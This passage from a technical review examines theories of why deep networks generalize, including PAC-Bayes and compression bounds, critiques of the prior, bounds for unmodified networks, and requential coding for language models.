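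The theoretical evidence is also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. They prove that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than ignoring the training data. They also prove that guess and check improves as the network gets deeper, until it generalizes perfectly, although this second proof covers only linear networks.

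Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for networks with ReLU units, a standard type that outputs zero for negative inputs. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d reproduces the true labelling rule, and a larger network of width W and depth D has its weights picked at random from all the settings that fit n training examples. The larger network's error on new examples is then at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The small network can be embedded in the large one in an enormous number of ways, so settings that behave like it make up most of those that fit. It plays much the same part as a short code in a compression bound, since both results require the data to have a simple explanation. The bound still weakens as the large network gets wider. If a share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound grows to the order of Wε, which is useless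 for a wide network unless corruption is very rare.

These results support the claim that networks can generalize without batch noise, and sometimes without gradient descent. Peleg and Hein measured a large benefit from the optimizer, however, so the results don't show that it contributes little. Wilson accepts that stochastic training can improve generalization, but argues that it isn't necessary for respectable generalization.

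### Does deep learning need a new theory of generalization?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiments that no one had yet found a precise formal measure by which such large networks are simple. They also proposed a test, which Wilson quotes from the 2021 version of their paper, that rules out any measure of generalization that gives the same value for real and random labels. Wilson replies that PAC-Bayes and related bounds "clearly pass this test", and that Kolmogorov complexity is the missing measure of simplicity. He argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", since these frameworks are decades old.

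Wilson argues that a model can safely be flexible enough to fit anything, as long as it is biased toward simple solutions among those that fit. He calls this a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with a polynomial of order 150 whose higher-order terms are penalized increasingly heavily. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. Similarly, a Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, fits partly altered CIFAR-10 labels without error and still predicts reasonably well, though its accuracy falls steadily as the share of altered labels grows.

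The compression bounds pass the test, as the shuffled-label experiment and the counting proof show. But the test is only a minimum requirement. The error rate on a validation set also passes, and Lotfi and colleagues say that it explains nothing. Not every PAC-Bayes measure passes. Zhang and Louis found that several measures computed from a network's weights typically don't respond to label corruption. One of the most trusted gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 under the same training settings, although the networks' test errors clearly differed.

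Wilson describes the opposing view as "quite mainstream". On this view, the ability to fit noise without harm, and to improve with more weights than the data seem to justify, is largely a feature of modern deep learning that existing theory cannot explain. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, restates part of this view, arguing that after the random-label experiments, no appeal to the simplicity of the class of networks could explain generalization. Wilson agrees that measures of the whole class cannot explain it, and blames their prominence in textbooks for the sense of mystery, but the objection does not apply to bounds on a single trained network. Wilson leaves open why training finds compressible networks and why larger networks seem more biased toward simple solutions.

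## What do the bounds leave unexplained, and have later bounds closed the gap?

Critics of the 2022 bounds ask whether the prior, rather than the theorem, explains why neural networks generalize. The bounds also apply to compressed networks instead of the ones people use, and they are tighter for small networks than for large ones.

### How much depends on the prior

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for a given training set and prior, the best bound any posterior can achieve depends only on the distribution of training errors among models drawn at random from the prior. This holds for most PAC-Bayes formulas, including the one in the 2022 paper. The architecture and the type of data affect the best bound only through that distribution.

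This is because the formula depends on the posterior only through its average training error and its KL divergence from the prior. If two models have the same training error, changing their relative weights from those in the prior leaves the average unchanged and can only increase the divergence. The best posterior therefore reweights the prior's models only by their training error.

A prior with a worse average training error can give a tighter bound if it puts enough weight on an excellent model. Suppose there are 500 training examples, and the prior is split evenly between a model that makes no training errors and one that is wrong half the time. The average training error is 25%, but a simple version of Catoni's bound gives 6.2%. A prior that puts all its weight on a model with 10% training error gives a bound of 15.5%.

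A tight bound therefore requires a prior that gives enough weight to good models. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that a bound of 1.5% from 60,000 examples requires the prior to put at least 5 × 10^(−12) of its weight on models with a training error below about 1.65%. A model that guesses every MNIST digit independently has less than a 10^(−50,000) chance of doing so well. Even if every model in the prior sorted the digits perfectly into 20 clusters and guessed only each cluster's label, the weight on models this accurate would be about 2 × 10^(−20), which is still too small.

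The theorem also applies to random labels. If the prior's models had the same distribution of training errors on random labels as on real ones, the best bound would be the same. A prior that yields a good bound must therefore favour models that fit real data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider this incompatible with treating the prior as a mere numerical device. They think the 2022 result shows the potential of the "compression heuristic" more than it shows any understanding that comes from PAC-Bayes.

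Wilson defends roughly the position they reject, writing that the prior "simply provides a mechanism to compute the bound".

The two positions are compatible, because Wilson describes when a bound is valid and Picard-Weibel and colleagues describe when it is tight. The universal prior gives the compressed CIFAR-10 network a weight of roughly 2^(−9,830), while a network that fits random labels almost certainly gets 2^(−166,000) or less. Under the theorem, a larger weight gives a stronger guarantee of generalization, but the theorem does not explain why real photographs and their labels allow such a short description, or why training finds one.

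### The compressed network and the one people use

The 2022 guarantees cover only the rounded networks. When Lotfi and colleagues trained from scratch, the rounded networks were not compressed copies of ordinary networks, and the true error of ordinary networks could be quite different from theirs.

Wilson replies that networks trained in a subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, so the bounds describe models of practical interest. The from-scratch result on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with this, because the compressed network misclassifies nearly a third of its training images. The reply is more convincing for transfer learning, where the compressed network misclassifies about 14%. Wilson adds that the ability to compress a large network into a small subspace is itself informative about generalization, and that the newer bounds for language models are not compression bounds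 in this sense. Those bounds still tend to cover a modified model, often one with weights rounded to about four bits, but such rounding reduces performance only slightly.

Another approach is to extend the guarantee from the compressed network to the original. Suzuki and colleagues did this in 2019, but according to *Bound to Disagree*, their result contains constants that nobody can compute. Grønlund and colleagues (2021) extended the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network, but those bounds were already vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed that in some cases trained networks generalize well, yet any bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for all of them at once is nearly vacuous, even if it covers only networks that gradient descent would find.

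### Bounds for unmodified image networks

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report much lower bounds for ordinary ImageNet networks than the 2022 paper's 93.5%. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and count the training images in each. Their bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts, the size of the training set and the confidence level. They computed it for 30 networks with up to 645 million weights. A large vision transformer with a test error of 20.3% gets a bound of 30.0% with the best choice of regions.

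However, the added term does not depend on the network, and with the best regions it is always 26.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet. The theorem should cover this network, because it lets the model depend on the training set in any way. The bound on its true error would be 4.8% plus 26.5 points, or 31.3%. But no network can have a true error below 99.9% on random labels, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated, and the ImageNet figures are not valid guarantees.

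*Bound to Disagree* takes a sounder approach, using a surrogate, a second network whose error is easier to bound. It adds the surrogate's error bound to an upper limit on how often the two networks disagree. This bounds the original network's error because if two classifiers give different answers on 5% of new images, their true errors differ by at most 5 percentage points. Measuring disagreement requires images that neither network has trained on, but these need no labels.

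The paper applies this to a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at 99% confidence. The table shows the bounds for these unmodified networks with four kinds of surrogate.

| How the surrogate gets its guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a random subset, count mistakes on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes, after pretraining on part of the data | 4.8% | 28.1% |
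| Compression, after pretraining on part of the data | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Measured test error of the unmodified network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The best result in both columns comes from an ordinary test on held-out images. In the compression row, the CIFAR-10 surrogate had already trained on half the training set, and the bound counts only the size of a later adjustment, about 0.03 kilobytes. That adjustment barely improved the network, if at all. These numbers have the same weakness as the 2022 bounds with data-dependent priors.

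Pick-To-Learn instead trains on a small, selected set of examples, and its bound depends on how many it needs. If a few training examples are enough to rebuild a network, it has little room to memorize the rest, so the rest serve almost as a test set, after a correction for using the data to choose the few. The bound accounts for all of the surrogate's learning. On MNIST it is far better than the 11.6% from 2022, but on CIFAR-10 it is close to the earlier 58.2%. The bound now covers an ordinary ResNet-18, though this requires some held-out images to measure disagreement.

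### Larger networks, worse bounds

Wider networks often generalize better, but the 2022 bounds do not reflect this. Lotfi and colleagues varied a width parameter k from 4 to 192 and got their best bound at 16. They also got a worse bound for a larger architecture, ResNet-18. It can exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, but the compression bound on its error was 74.7%, compared with 58.2% for the ten-layer network with about 63,000 weights.

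Wilson's group also looked for double descent, in which test error falls as networks grow, rises around the point where they become just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. The bounds showed this pattern only when every width used the same subspace dimension. Wilson cites the experiment as evidence that larger networks can be more compressible at a similar training error, but it does not show that larger networks get better bounds when each width uses the dimension that suits it best.

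Wilson also writes that recent bounds can become tighter as the number of parameters grows, and cites the 2022 paper as one example. The width test is evidence against this for networks trained from scratch. The best transfer bounds came from a larger network, but it had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had also found a smaller KL divergence in larger networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute this to training the prior on part of the data. Larger networks generalize better after that training, so the posterior can stay closer to the prior, but why they generalize better remains unexplained. With a data-independent prior, Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect the divergence to grow with network size if the added weights make a typical model from the prior worse.

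This doesn't prove that large networks learn complicated functions, because the compression method may miss a shorter description. If a network with a billion weights trains briefly on a few examples, its starting weights and those examples are enough to reproduce it, but storing its rounded final weights would still take hundreds of megabytes.

### Language models

Much of the later work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of one). In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Wilson and others combined subspace training with small add-on matrices and obtained bounds for models with nearly a billion weights, with better bounds for larger models. But they counted each document as one example, which left so few examples that the models had to be severely compressed and wrote poor text.

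*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), also from Lotfi, Wilson and others, uses tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens depend on one another, so the bounds needed a theorem that does not assume independence. Because there are far more tokens than documents, milder compression was enough, and the bounds extended to a model with 70 billion weights.

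In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (2025), Finzi, Wilson and others studied models whose training data grow in proportion to their size, at about 20 tokens per weight. They rounded the weights to about four bits each, so the compressed models took the same number of bits per training token at every size. The bounds still improved with scale, because larger models' losses varied less and rounding reduced their accuracy less. The method could not show whether larger models also contain less information per token.

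### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by encoding how a model was trained instead of its final weights. They compress a model called the student. A second model, called the teacher, trains on real data and helps produce the code but is not part of it.

1. The encoder and decoder agree on the student's starting weights, the training rule, the batch size, the number of steps and a random seed.
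2. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate training batches. The decoder can regenerate the same series from the seed.
3. The encoder picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the chosen batch look like a random draw from the teacher. In the simplest version, it goes through the series and is more likely to accept a batch if the teacher finds it more probable than the student does.
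4. The encoder writes down the number of the chosen candidate.
5. Both sides train the student on that batch and go on to the next step.

If P is the student's distribution over batches and Q is the teacher's, the number in step 4 takes on average at most

KL(Q‖P) + 2 log2(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21 bits

with the KL divergence measured in bits. When the two models agree, almost any candidate will do and the choice costs only a few bits. With large batches, the first term makes up nearly all of the total. The code therefore pays for what the teacher adds to the student at each step, however many weights the student has.

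An older method, prequential coding, also records training instead of weights, but it has to store the exact training data. It uses bits to encode every unpredictable word, even after the model has stopped learning from such words. In tests with 100-million-weight models, requential coding needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token.

Producing the code would be impractically slow because the encoder would have to search about 2^KL candidates at each step. But the bound only requires that such a code exists and that its length is known, so Qiu and colleagues draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the KL divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The actual code length would vary randomly, but they estimate that for a 100-million-weight model the variation is below 1% with 99% probability.

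They then insert the length into the bound from Finzi and colleagues:

true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C

Here the loss is the average of −ln of the probability the model gave the correct next token. V is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is approximately L ln 2 / D for a code of L bits and D training tokens. The true loss is the expected loss of a slightly smoothed version of the model if each next token were redrawn after the same preceding text. This is not quite the same as the loss on new documents.

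With 20 training tokens per weight, a code of four bits per weight gives C ≈ 0.139 at every model size. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the term C ln V is 1.5. Qiu and colleagues report codes of around one bit per weight for such models, which would reduce this term to less than 0.4.

Their main finding reverses the width result from 2022. Among models trained to the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes, even though the largest had about a hundred times as many weights as the smallest. The bounds also improved with size. For models trained on 2 billion tokens of web text, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 as the number of weights grew from 1.7 million to 247 million. When the training data grew along with the model, the code length per weight fell as a power law. If that trend continues, the gap between the bound and the training loss will approach zero.

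The comparison between students of different sizes is not entirely even, because decoding a larger student takes more computation. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the larger students' advantage, and suggest that large models could help compress small ones further. Their code length also can only increase during training, so it still includes information that the student has since forgotten.

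The guarantee covers the student, which learned from generated text, and not the teacher, which trained on real data. This is the same problem as when a bound covers a compressed model but not the original, although in Qiu and colleagues' experiments the student's loss stays close to the teacher's. The method also needs a model that can generate its own training examples. Qiu and colleagues tested it on images, but with models that predict one pixel after another. An image classifier produces labels, not images, so requential coding in this form cannot explain why wider classifiers generalize better.
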